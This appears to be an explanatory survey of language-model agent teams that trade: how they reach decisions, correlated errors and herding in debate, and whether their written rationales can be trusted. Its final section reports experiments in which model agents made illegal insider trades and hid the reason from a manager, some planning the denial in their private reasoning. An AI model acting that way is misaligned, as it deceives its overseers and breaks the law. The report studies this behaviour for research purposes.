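# Overseeing teams of language-model agents that trade: herding, unverified reasoning and human control

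## How a team of language-model agents decides on a trade

In automated trading, an agent team is a group of language-model agents with different roles that together make one firm's trading decision. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a news search or a brokerage account, and lets its output trigger actions. In a typical team, one agent analyzes a company's financial statements, another analyzes news about the company, two more exchange arguments about whether to buy, and a last one approves the order.

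Language-model systems that handle a trade from start to finish began to appear around 2022. By the end of September 2026, *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) had gathered 185 studies of such systems and the work they build on. In 80 of these studies, a system produced trades and the researchers measured the results. Retail brokerages also began accepting trading agents in 2026.

### Orders, positions and price impact

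An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an asset, such as shares. A market order trades at the best prices available, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. A position is what the trader holds afterwards. A long position gains when the price rises, while a short position, which a trader typically opens by selling borrowed shares, gains when it falls. A stop-loss is a standing instruction to close a position if the price reaches a chosen level.

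Volatility measures how much a price moves, usually as the standard deviation of its percentage changes. For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, a 1% fall in a day is ordinary, but a 6% fall is unusual.

Buying tends to push a price up and selling tends to push it down, an effect that traders call price impact. Take an invented pump maker, Halden, whose shares trade at about $40. Sellers are offering 500 shares at $40.00, 400 at $40.05 and 300 at $40.10. A market order for 1,200 shares uses up all three offers. The buyer pays $40.04 a share on average, and the next buyer has to pay more than $40.10. For larger orders traders rely on approximations. The one that Letteri (2026), in *AgenticAITA*, uses for cryptocurrency trading puts the price move at

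λ × σ × √(Q/V) × P

where P is the price, σ the volatility, Q the size of the order, V the volume that usually trades while the order is being filled, and λ a constant of about 0.8. If σ is 1% and the order makes up 1% of the volume, the price moves by 0.08%. An order four times as large moves it by 0.16%. One small investor can ignore this, but a thousand automated accounts selling the same share in the same minute cannot.

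A backtest runs a strategy over past prices and adds up what it would have earned. Much of the evidence on agent teams comes from backtests because they cost little and put no money at risk. But past prices cannot react to the strategy's own orders, so a backtest leaves out price impact unless the tester adds an estimate of it. Later information can also leak into the test. Xia and colleagues warn that news archives often record when an item came out, not when a trading system could have received it, and that some companies' disclosures change after their first release. Of the 80 tested systems in their survey, 50 were reported to have a proper separation in time between the data used to build the system and the data used to test it, and 47 were reported with explicit trading costs.

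### Written rules and language models

Computers have traded by written rules for decades. A simple rule might be to buy a share when its average price over the last 50 days rises above its average over the last 200, and sell when it drops back below. Anyone with the code can read this rule and work out in advance which trades it will produce from a given set of prices, and the answer is the same every time. Many firms also use statistical models trained on past data. These are much harder to read, but they still turn a list of numbers into another number, such as a predicted return.

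A language-model agent takes in text as well as numbers. It can look things up, run calculations, store notes on earlier trades and write several paragraphs of reasoning before it chooses an action. It is attractive because it can respond to events that no programmer wrote a rule for, such as a chief executive's resignation or a strange lawsuit. But it is less predictable than a program that follows fixed rules. The same inputs may lead to a different order on a second run, and nobody can execute the written reasoning to check the result.

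### One purchase through TradingAgents

Human investment firms rarely leave a large trade to one person. The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) describes an arrangement in which portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge them, investment committees approve allocations, and compliance staff review the activity afterwards. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulates a firm along these lines and has become a standard reference for agent teams. Each employee in the simulated firm is a language model with written instructions that give it a name, role, goal, constraints and tools.

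Suppose the team manages $1 million and is considering a trade in Halden, whose shares sell for $40. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the design.

Four analyst agents start at the same time. The fundamentals analyst reads the financial statements and finds sales up 9%. The sentiment analyst scores posts on Reddit and X and finds them enthusiastic. The news analyst finds a large new contract with a city's water utility. The technical analyst, which works only from price and volume patterns, reports that the share has risen 12% in a month and may be due for a pause. Each writes a short structured report into a shared record, where the other agents look up what they need. Xiao and colleagues preferred this to one long conversation because details get lost or change as messages pass from agent to agent.

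Two researcher agents then debate the trade, working from the same four reports. The bullish one must argue for buying, and it stresses that the contract secures two years of sales. The bearish one must argue against, and it points out that a single customer will now account for a third of revenue and that the recent rise suggests other investors already know about the contract. They answer each other in ordinary prose for a number of rounds set by a facilitator agent. The facilitator then reads the exchange, chooses the side that prevailed rather than averaging the two views, and enters it in the record. In this example, the case for buying prevails.

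The trader agent now turns an opinion into a proposal, deciding on the timing and size of the trade. It proposes to buy 2,000 shares, an $80,000 position, and attaches a rationale, which is an agent's written reasons for a trade. In this design, the risk team reads the rationale as part of its work.

That team's three agents, instructed to be risk-seeking, neutral and conservative, hold a second debate under a facilitator. The risk-seeking agent supports buying the full 2,000 shares. The conservative agent proposes 600, with a stop-loss at $37, and the neutral agent suggests 1,200. Finally, a fund-manager agent reads the discussion, chooses 1,200 shares with the stop-loss, and approves the order. If Halden falls and the stop-loss sells at exactly $37, the portfolio loses about $3,650, or just under 0.4%. In a sudden drop, the shares may sell well below $37, which would make the loss larger.

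No person took part in these decisions. Even the fund manager who approved the trades was a language model. The agents may be more alike than their job titles suggest, since Xiao and colleagues gave the analysts, researchers and trader the same class of slower "deep-thinking" model, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, and used faster models to fetch and summarise data. Each decision took 11 calls to language models and more than 20 to other tools, so the team decided slowly by the standards of automated trading.

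In a backtest covering January to March 2024, the team earned 26.6% on Apple shares, while buying and holding them lost 5.2%. It earned 24.4% on Alphabet and 23.2% on Amazon. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of returns, reached 8.21 for Apple. Xiao and colleagues regard anything above 3 as excellent, and attribute the figure to the small number of setbacks the system met in that period. Results from three months and three large technology companies are weak evidence of skill. The backtest compared the team with buy-and-hold and four fixed trading rules, but not with a single language model working alone, so it cannot show whether the debate contributed anything.

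### Why use several agents

The designers justify debate partly by analogy with human firms and partly by citing earlier experiments. Xiao and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which language models debated one another's answers, and expect discussion to deepen the reasoning and bring in different perspectives. An agent told to attack a proposal may find a flaw that the proposing agent had no reason to look for. Letteri argues for separate roles even without a debate, because a single model that has to analyse the market, judge the risk and decide on the trade all at once is prone to confirm its own first idea. Both arguments depend on the agents making different mistakes, because a critic with the same blind spot as the proposer will miss the same flaws.

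Some teams work without debate. In FinCon, another research design, a manager agent weighs the findings of a group of analyst agents. Letteri designed AgenticAITA, a chain of three agents, to run without human intervention. A simple program checks prices every minute and activates the agents only when the latest move is at least 0.3%, or at least two standard deviations above the average of the last 30 readings. An analyst agent then proposes to buy, sell short or wait, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, an entry price, a stop-loss, a target, a position size and its reasoning.

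Ordinary code checks the proposal before any other model sees it. The confidence must be at least 0.60, the stop-loss must be within 2% of the entry price, and the position must not exceed $500. The code blocks any proposal that fails a check, however persuasive the analyst's text is. A risk-manager agent then reviews the remaining proposals and can reject or resize them before passing those it approves to an executor agent.

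Letteri ran the system for five days in April 2026 on live cryptocurrency prices, with the order-placing step switched off. It started 157 times and made 139 simulated trades, which together lost $15.07 on a total traded value of $26,079, before trading costs. The analyst, the first agent in the team, proposed buying in 142 of the 157 cases, during a week in which bitcoin fell by about 15%. Letteri does not claim a trading edge from so short a run. In 13 of the 18 cases that ended without a trade, the analyst had chosen to wait. The other five failed the fixed checks, which are a few lines of ordinary code. The risk-manager model therefore rejected none of the trades that reached it, though it could still adjust their size. This is evidence against Letteri's reading of the 18 cases as proof of genuine negotiation between the agents.

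### Prototypes and systems that handle money

Most of these designs do not trade in live markets, at least in their published form. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic designs. Seven had released code, but none of the releases included the part that would send an order to a market. Four of the seven also lacked a component that their own papers or documentation described. Letteri's comparison table lists AgenticAITA as having live execution, but every experiment was a dry run. The prototypes still matter because, as Wang and Saxena point out, people who build real trading agents copy a handful of published designs. The most popular one has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

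Agents with access to real money are most visible in retail accounts. In May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents. By 29 September, it reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for this purpose and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described this as agents "transacting" 30 million times a day, which is a much stronger claim. The figure doesn't show how many trades agents make, because Robinhood's tools also supply market data and looking up a price may well count as a use.

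On the same day, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app for customers with no technical knowledge. Roberts reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but Robinhood said the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The customer names the agent, picks a model and gives instructions in plain English. The agent can spend only the money in a separate account, and the customer must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. This is a single agent with a brokerage account, not a simulated firm, though a customer who connects an outside system could presumably connect a whole team. According to Roberts, eToro, Public and Coinbase also allow outside agents. Wang and Saxena name two more services, RockAlpha and Composer, whose agents manage real money.

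Large asset managers use agents at an earlier stage. Man Group, which manages more than $225 billion, uses them as quantitative researchers that search 40 years of data for patterns that predict returns, its finance chief Antoine Forterre said in FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). Its best-known system, AlphaGPT, was made public in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). AlphaGPT proposes a trading signal, writes the code for it and backtests it. Staff review every step and developers read the code line by line, then an investment committee decides whether the signal may trade, portfolio manager Ziang Fang said in AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reports that several dozen signals had been approved.

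In this case, the trades follow a coded rule that an agent wrote and people approved, which is much closer to conventional algorithmic trading than to the Halden purchase. The agent does the research but does not place the trades, so the CFA Institute post overstates the case when it cites AlphaGPT as a sign that the technology for autonomous trading now exists.

Professional traders who spoke to Risk.net in November 2026 called agentic traders "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They are hardly neutral about whether software can do their jobs, but their view fits Man Group's approach of automating the research and keeping people between the idea and the order. Retail investors, who trade far smaller sums, can already remove that human step by changing their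 settings.

Suppose the news of Halden's contract was false. Both researchers, the trader and the risk team draw on the same mistaken report, and if they run on similar models, they may all miss the same warning signs. This is a correlated error, a mistake that several agents tend to make at the same time, so it does not average out. Agents at other firms may be making it too. The rationale on file will look sensible, but nobody has verified that the reasons in it produced the order. The person who answers for the account may have lost control of it, either because approving trades has become a habit or because the order went out before anyone could step in.

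## Shared errors and the loss of disagreement in debate

Adding agents to a team helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each judge whether Halden's shares will beat the market next month, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time, because at least three agents must be wrong for the vote to be wrong. If the five are copies that always give the same answer, the vote is still right only 60% of the time, and the money spent on the other four is wasted. Voting can also make a team less accurate than its members. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

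### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. The usual measure is the correlation of their errors, ρ, which is 0 when one agent's error gives no information about another's and 1 when the errors always move together. Let N agents each estimate what a Halden share is worth, let each estimate have an error variance of σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is then

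σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

This formula comes from adding the N variances and the N(N − 1) pairwise covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing by N². The first term in the brackets shrinks as agents join the team, but the second does not. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the second term a floor and applies the same formula to traders at different firms.

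If a single agent's estimate is typically off by $4, the average of five independent agents is typically off by $1.79. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically off by $3.30. Expanding the team to fifty agents reduces the error to $3.12, and adding more agents cannot reduce it below $3.10.

The effective number of agents expresses the same thing as a head count. It is the number of fully independent agents whose average would be just as precise:

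N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Five agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent agents. As the number of agents grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

These formulas cover only the part of the error that varies from case to case. If every agent overvalues every share by $3, averaging does not remove that error. The correlation ρ also does not determine by itself how often a majority vote will be right, because that depends on how the agents fail together. If five agents, each right 60% of the time, give one shared answer on 60% of questions and err independently on the rest, ρ is 0.6 and the majority is right about 63% of the time. Other patterns of failure with the same ρ give different results.

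### Different models, same mistakes

An obvious way to lower ρ is to build the team from different companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random picking. On a second leaderboard, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

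Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models with the same architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

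Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Raw agreement is misleading for good models, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by both being right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide the result by the largest possible excess over chance. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive score means they agree more. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures near-misses. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy, compared each model with others in its band from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

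This matters for any agent that reviews another's work. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key, the models gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A fund-manager agent may be lenient in the same way towards an analyst that runs on a similar model. Both studies measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and used models that are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current trading teams.

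*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how few independent opinions a large team can contain. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet play money on which of two answers to a quiz question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market price picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Going from 5 agents to 40 brought no improvement.

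Begin and colleagues trace much of this to preference optimization, a training step that pushes a model towards the kind of answer that raters preferred. In Tulu 3, a model family whose developer released versions from before and after that step, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. If this is right, the training that makes models pleasant to use also makes copies of them less useful to one another in debate. However, the quiz questions test popular misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues accept that this may inflate the correlation.

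The average correlation between models can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same questions to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. If a team has to choose among its members' answers, neither a vote nor a judge can give it the right answer to such a problem. For a trading firm, the effective number is therefore best used as a guide to ordinary days, since it may understate the risk that every agent is wrong at once.

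*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) examined trading rather than quiz questions or mathematics. It recorded live Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American shares, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. The models did not see one another's answers. When all three made a call on the same share on the same day, the calls were unanimously Buy in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a market fall. The correlation of errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

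Because the calls were live, the models could not have seen the outcomes in training. The 0.96 correlation follows almost automatically from their near-unanimity, since three models that all recommend buying the same share are bound to be right or wrong together. Zhang did not count a recommendation to hold as a call. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells over the period, but the record of calls made by all three models can include only about 30 of them, so most must have fallen on days when Claude or Gemini made no call. The 97% figure therefore probably overstates how alike the models were. They still clearly shared a tilt towards buying. Of Claude's 1,109 calls, 1,089 were Buys.

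Agents' errors are not always highly correlated. *TriAgent* (2026) describes a committee that labels financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative. When at least one of two members mislabelled a sentence, both did so only 13% to 15% of the time. But the test used only sentences on which all the human labellers had agreed, so the task had a clear answer, unlike the question of whether a share will rise, which has none at the time of the trade.

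### What debate does to separate opinions

All these correlations arise before the agents communicate. Deliberation, in which agents exchange proposals, criticisms and revisions, is meant to remove errors, but it also exposes each agent to the others' conclusions, which can make their remaining errors more alike.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of having several agents from that of letting them debate. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven standard tests. In one condition, a program took the most common first answer. In the others, the agents read their peers' answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before the vote. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

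| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best, and accuracy fell as the debate went on. For Qwen, the gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes entirely from the two arithmetic tests. On the other five tests, which cover subjects such as medicine and common sense, two rounds did as well as voting or slightly better. Investment judgments look more like those five tests than like arithmetic, so for trading, the table is stronger evidence against long debates than against short ones.

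Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent holds some weight of belief in each possible answer. For each peer's reply it reads, the agent adds one unit of weight to the answer given. Suppose all the agents put 60% of their belief on the right answer. Each reply then has a 60% chance of being right, so reading it may raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but the expected belief stays at 60%. This kind of process is called a martingale. A single debate may move the group towards the right answer or a wrong one, depending on which answers agents happen to give early on, but on average it does not strengthen their belief in the right answer.

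The proof assumes that all the agents are alike and that every reply counts equally. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that seems to contradict it, in which debate can beat a vote if at least one reply in the pool is strongly consistent with the truth. The two are compatible because the second theorem gives good replies an advantage that the first leaves out. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes two ways to create such an advantage. Starting from more varied answers makes it more likely that a correct one is present, and weighting each answer by the agent's stated confidence helps if confident agents are right more often. Current models may not meet that condition. The agents in Begin and colleagues' market reported confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 but were right about 70% of the time.

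Real debates can also do worse than the martingale model predicts. Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with whoever they are talking to, including other models. An agent that was right may therefore give way simply because its peers disagree. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a manual review of 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer, but the final selection step did not choose it. Because the review covered only failed debates, it does not measure how often debate fails. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model did better by correcting their own work in isolation than by debating without guidance.

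*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that two debaters with a judge were more accurate than setups without one. However, the more readily the judge echoed the debaters, the more often a disagreement ended in a wrong answer. In TradingAgents, the facilitator that picks the winning side of the Halden debate has the same job as this judge.

### Debate over a portfolio

Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) studied this question in investing in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*. In their Stanford study, agents received a memo on the previous quarter, with prices, company filings, news and interest rates, and had to divide a sum of money among a list of shares. In each round, every agent proposed an allocation, criticized the other agents' proposals, and revised its own in response to their criticism. After the last round, either a judge model wrote the final portfolio or a program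 averaged the agents' last versions. Each agent specialized in an area such as the wider economy, company value, risk or price patterns, and most ran on GPT-5 mini.

In this backtest, the largest experiments used 35 scenarios, each pairing a quarter between late 2021 and 2025 with a list of 3 to 35 shares. The team bought shares on the first day of the quarter and held them to the end. A stronger model, GPT-5, scored the agents' reasoning on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and claims about causes.

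Runs with higher-scoring arguments did not make more money. Across 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with total return, neither reliably different from zero. The scores in these runs had a standard deviation of only 0.02 around an average of 0.84, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect. But when Huang and colleagues deliberately raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84 by using more detailed instructions, returns did not consistently improve.

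The debate teams also usually failed to beat equal weighting, which puts the same amount into every share on the list and requires no opinion about them. Debate portfolios earned more in only 33% of 455 runs. Many runs repeat the same scenarios, so they amount to far fewer than 455 separate tests, but the result was similar in every experiment, ranging from 30% to 40%.

Huang and colleagues blame convergence, in which agents move towards the same answer during deliberation. They measured it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each agent's allocation with the average of all the allocations. The divergence is zero when the allocations are identical and grows as they overlap less, reaching 1 on the usual scale for two agents with no overlap. Suppose one agent proposes 70% in Halden and 30% in cash, while another proposes 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.19. If they revise their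 Halden holdings to 50% and 40%, it drops to 0.007. The average holding in Halden is 45% both times, but a reader who saw only the second pair of proposals would think the two agents had independently reached nearly the same view.

Most of the disagreement disappeared between the first proposal and the first revision, so a controller that adjusted how combative the agents were in later rounds came too late to make much difference. In one debate with four agents and five rounds, the agents began with between 10% and 50% of the portfolio in cash and ended with between 55% and 61%. Huang and colleagues suggest that caution wins such arguments because a low-risk position is easy to defend and hard to attack, even when it isn't the most profitable.

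The one clear benefit found was a lower maximum drawdown. With one set of instructions, averaging three agents' proposals gave an average maximum drawdown of 9.3%, and a round of critique and revision followed by a judge lowered it to 8.9%. But debate also raised the share of uninvested cash from 7.5% to 12.6%, and holding that much cash in the averaged portfolio would by itself lower its drawdown to about 8.8%. The debate seems to have reduced risk by keeping more money out of the market, which an investor can do without any agents. A three-agent debate with more detailed instructions looked much better, with a drawdown of 5.3% against 9.7% for a single agent, but it covered only three scenarios.

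Huang and colleagues tried to stop this convergence in a team of two agents, one analyzing the economy and the other price patterns. A program measured how much the agents diverged before and after revising. If the divergence had fallen by more than a fifth, the agents had to revise again and were told to change no more than 10% of their portfolio. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.64. Gentler requests to stay independent had no measurable effect. The researchers think the cap worked because it preserved the view of the price-pattern agent, which otherwise tended to defer to the other agent.

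A difference of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the cap did nothing. That is less impressive because it was the best of three such experiments. When the team gained a third agent, the improvement shrank to 0.04 and was indistinguishable from zero. Even with the cap, the two-agent team earned an average of 2.6% a quarter, while equal weighting earned 4.5%. The experiment supports the idea that losing disagreement hurts performance, but it gives no reason to expect that restoring disagreement would make a team profitable.

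All of these results have other weaknesses. Many setups ran on only two or three scenarios. The historical prices may have been in the models' training data, which would reward an agent for recalling which shares did well. The backtests left out trading costs, although these matter less for a team that trades once a quarter than for one that trades daily.

### Agreement as a filter

Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRUSTTRADE* that trading agents tend to believe whatever they retrieve. Their Harvard system, TrustTrade, addresses this with selective consensus, which gives more weight to claims that separate reports agree on. Several models each write a report on the same share. Software breaks the reports into single claims, such as "revenue rose 9%", and groups claims from different reports that are similar enough in meaning and, where there are numbers, in value. A group scores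 highly if many reports contributed to it and its claims match closely. The trading agent relies mainly on the high-scoring groups.

In a backtest on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia for the first quarter of 2024, this filter raised the average return from about 10% to 26% and the maximum drawdown from about 3% to 8%. Since gains and losses grew by about the same factor, the filtered team may simply have held more of the shares. The researchers also ran the full system, which adds price indicators and a memory of past trades, on each day's new data from 1 January to 18 February 2026. It did better than single models, with steadier results, but seven weeks of data on three shares is too little for firm conclusions.

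The filter should work well against random errors. If each of three models independently invents a particular false figure 10% of the time, all three will report it once in a thousand cases. But if all three take the figure from the same mistaken news item, they will report it together whenever that item turns up. The false story about Halden's contract would get the highest score. A lone report that the water utility had not yet chosen a supplier would score badly, and the trader might ignore it. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress evidence that is correct but in the minority.

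TrustTrade conflicts less with the Stanford results than it seems to. Its models write their reports without reading one another's, so at least their agreement does not come from persuasion, and they agree on facts rather than positions. A team could discard figures that only one model reports and still protect different views of how much the remaining facts matter. The important step would be to count sources instead of models, since ten reports based on one article are one piece of evidence.

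### Four ways to keep agents independent

Mixing models is the simplest remedy, and it helped in Begin and colleagues' quiz experiments. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same small model and 0.40 between different small models, which raises the effective number of independent members in a team of ten from 1.4 to 2.2. Mixing made less difference among the stronger models that Chen tested. The correlation fell from 0.53 within a developer's family to 0.46 across families on a broad mix of questions, and from 0.40 to 0.38 on a harder test. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated answers from a single model when the members were equally good, but combinations rarely beat the best single model.

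Mixed teams can also lose their diversity of views once they start debating. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that groups of different models frequently converged on wrong answers. In one of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, a sharp market fall in 2022, teams with different mixtures of GPT and Gemini produced identical portfolios, split equally among the shares. An equal split is such an obvious fallback that the debate may not have caused the agreement. Teams that combined GPT with Claude kept more of their disagreement, but their agents often ignored criticism altogether, which preserves diversity without making the debate more useful.

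Giving agents separate evidence has better support. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes InfoDelphi, a forecasting system whose agents all run on one model but read different selections of documents. Half of the documents go to every agent, and each of the rest goes to only one. The agents then exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not their probabilities, because other agents could copy a bare number but could not check it.

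A simple model shows why giving agents some private documents should work. If each agent's error is the average of a part due to shared documents and a part due to private ones, and the two parts vary equally and independently, the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5, down from 1 when all documents are shared. In forecasting tests that involved no trading, InfoDelphi's Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) was 13% better than the best rival method's on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and 18% better on 231 questions from another collection. The second result is more reliable because the researchers fitted some settings to the Polymarket questions. When they gave every agent the same documents, most of the benefit of deliberation vanished.

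TradingAgents comes close to this design because its four analysts read different material, but the separation is lost when the bullish and bearish researchers both work from the same four reports. A firm could instead give one researcher the company's filings and the other the news, and have them share sources only after each had recorded a first view. This wouldn't protect the team from a false story that had reached both sets of documents.

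Shorter debates are easy to try, and the table above suggests that two rounds are better than five. Huang and colleagues also saw worse returns from a four-agent, five-round debate than from a three-agent, two-round one. With only two and three scenarios, this is very weak evidence. If most of the disagreement disappears at the first revision, cutting the later rounds preserves little of it. In that case, it is more consistent to skip the revision and average the first proposals. With the instructions that gave the best returns, averaging earned 4.6% a quarter and debating earned 4.5%, so debating took extra computation without improving returns.

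The last remedy is a designated dissenter. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, giving ten copies of one model different roles, including a sceptic, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. That raised the effective number from about 1.6 to 2.1, nearly as much as adding a second model family. But all ten roles changed at once, so the sceptic's own contribution is unknown. Huang and colleagues built a devil's advocate into their system but report no separate result for it. The bearish researcher in TradingAgents argues against every purchase because its instructions require it to, so its objecting to Halden carries no information. Only the content of the objection can help, and a dissenter that has read the same false report as everyone else may challenge the price, timing and size of the trade but not the existence of the contract.

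## Whether the stated reasons for a trade can be trusted

The agents' debate produces a written argument, which the person responsible for the trade will usually read first. Suppose the trader agent justifies the Halden purchase by citing the new contract with the water utility, and puts the chance that the share will beat the market at 80%. This rationale could mislead its reader in four ways.

The contract may have had little to do with the order. If the model buys almost any share that has risen for a month, it would have bought Halden anyway, and the contract merely sounds like a better reason. Faithfulness is how closely a rationale reflects what produced the decision. Even a faithful rationale can be wrong, because the contract may not exist. The agent's confidence may also be unjustified, if shares it gives an 80% chance of beating the market do so only half the time. And in a backtest,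 the model may already know the outcome because its training data included articles about Halden's later rise, in which case it would be writing a rationale to fit an outcome it remembers.

Each of these needs its own check, because confirming the contract by phone with the water utility doesn't show why the model placed the order.

### A false report about an insider tip

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran the best-known experiment on faithfulness in trading. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, play Alpha, an automated investment manager at an invented firm. The firm was pressing for better results, and a colleague told Alpha about a merger that was not yet public. Buying shares on such a tip is illegal insider trading. Alpha then had to report the trade to a manager called Amy. The instructions did not tell the model to lie.

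Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that GPT-4 bought the shares more often than not, and that it usually concealed why in its reports to Amy. The firmest instruction to avoid illegal trades made them very rare but did not eliminate them.

Models newer than GPT-4 have behaved the same way. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the scenario on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and the pressure from a mild risk of detection to a threat to the organization's survival, and ran each combination 100 times. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported on it.

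| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Hid the tip in the report | 90.8% of those trades | 91.4% of those trades |
| Still hid it when the manager asked directly | 96.5% of those reports | 99.8% of those reports |
| All of the above | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

Agents working in a team made illegal trades nearly twice as often as agents working alone. After making such a trade, an agent concealed the reason about nine times in ten, whether or not it had colleagues. The experiment's design may partly explain the increase in illegal trades. The information agent's job was to pass on both public and private signals, so the tip reached the trading agent as part of a colleague's briefing. Real teams divide their work in much the same way, so the effect could still matter outside the experiment.

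Ethical instructions also restrained the teams less than the 2023 result would suggest. When the organization's survival was at stake, teams with these instructions still traded on the tip and kept hiding it in 80% of runs. That rate was 71 percentage points higher than for single agents with the same instructions.

Onyame and colleagues describe one case in which a Llama model gave two different accounts of the same trade. In its private reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer, it noted that it had acted on inside information and planned to deny doing so. In its reply to the manager, it attributed the trade to market trends and technical indicators. A firm that stored both texts could have caught the false report, but the reply alone would have looked like an ordinary explanation.

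These results come from a scripted simulation in which another language model judged the answers. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honest answers, none of them about insider trading, the rate for teams in the last row of the table fell from 62% to 30%. A further training step guided by a smaller, honest model lowered it to 15%. The judge saw the trade, the report and the follow-up answer, so the lower rates show that false reports became rarer but don't establish that the private reasoning became a better record of how the models decided.

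Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, disputes what the 2023 experiment shows about GPT-4. The script supplied the role, the tip and the pressure, and GPT-4 continued the story. The experimenters also had the model choose each word partly at random, so it could have given a false answer even if it favored the truthful one. To separate these possibilities, Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how strongly each favored an answer before any words were chosen at random.

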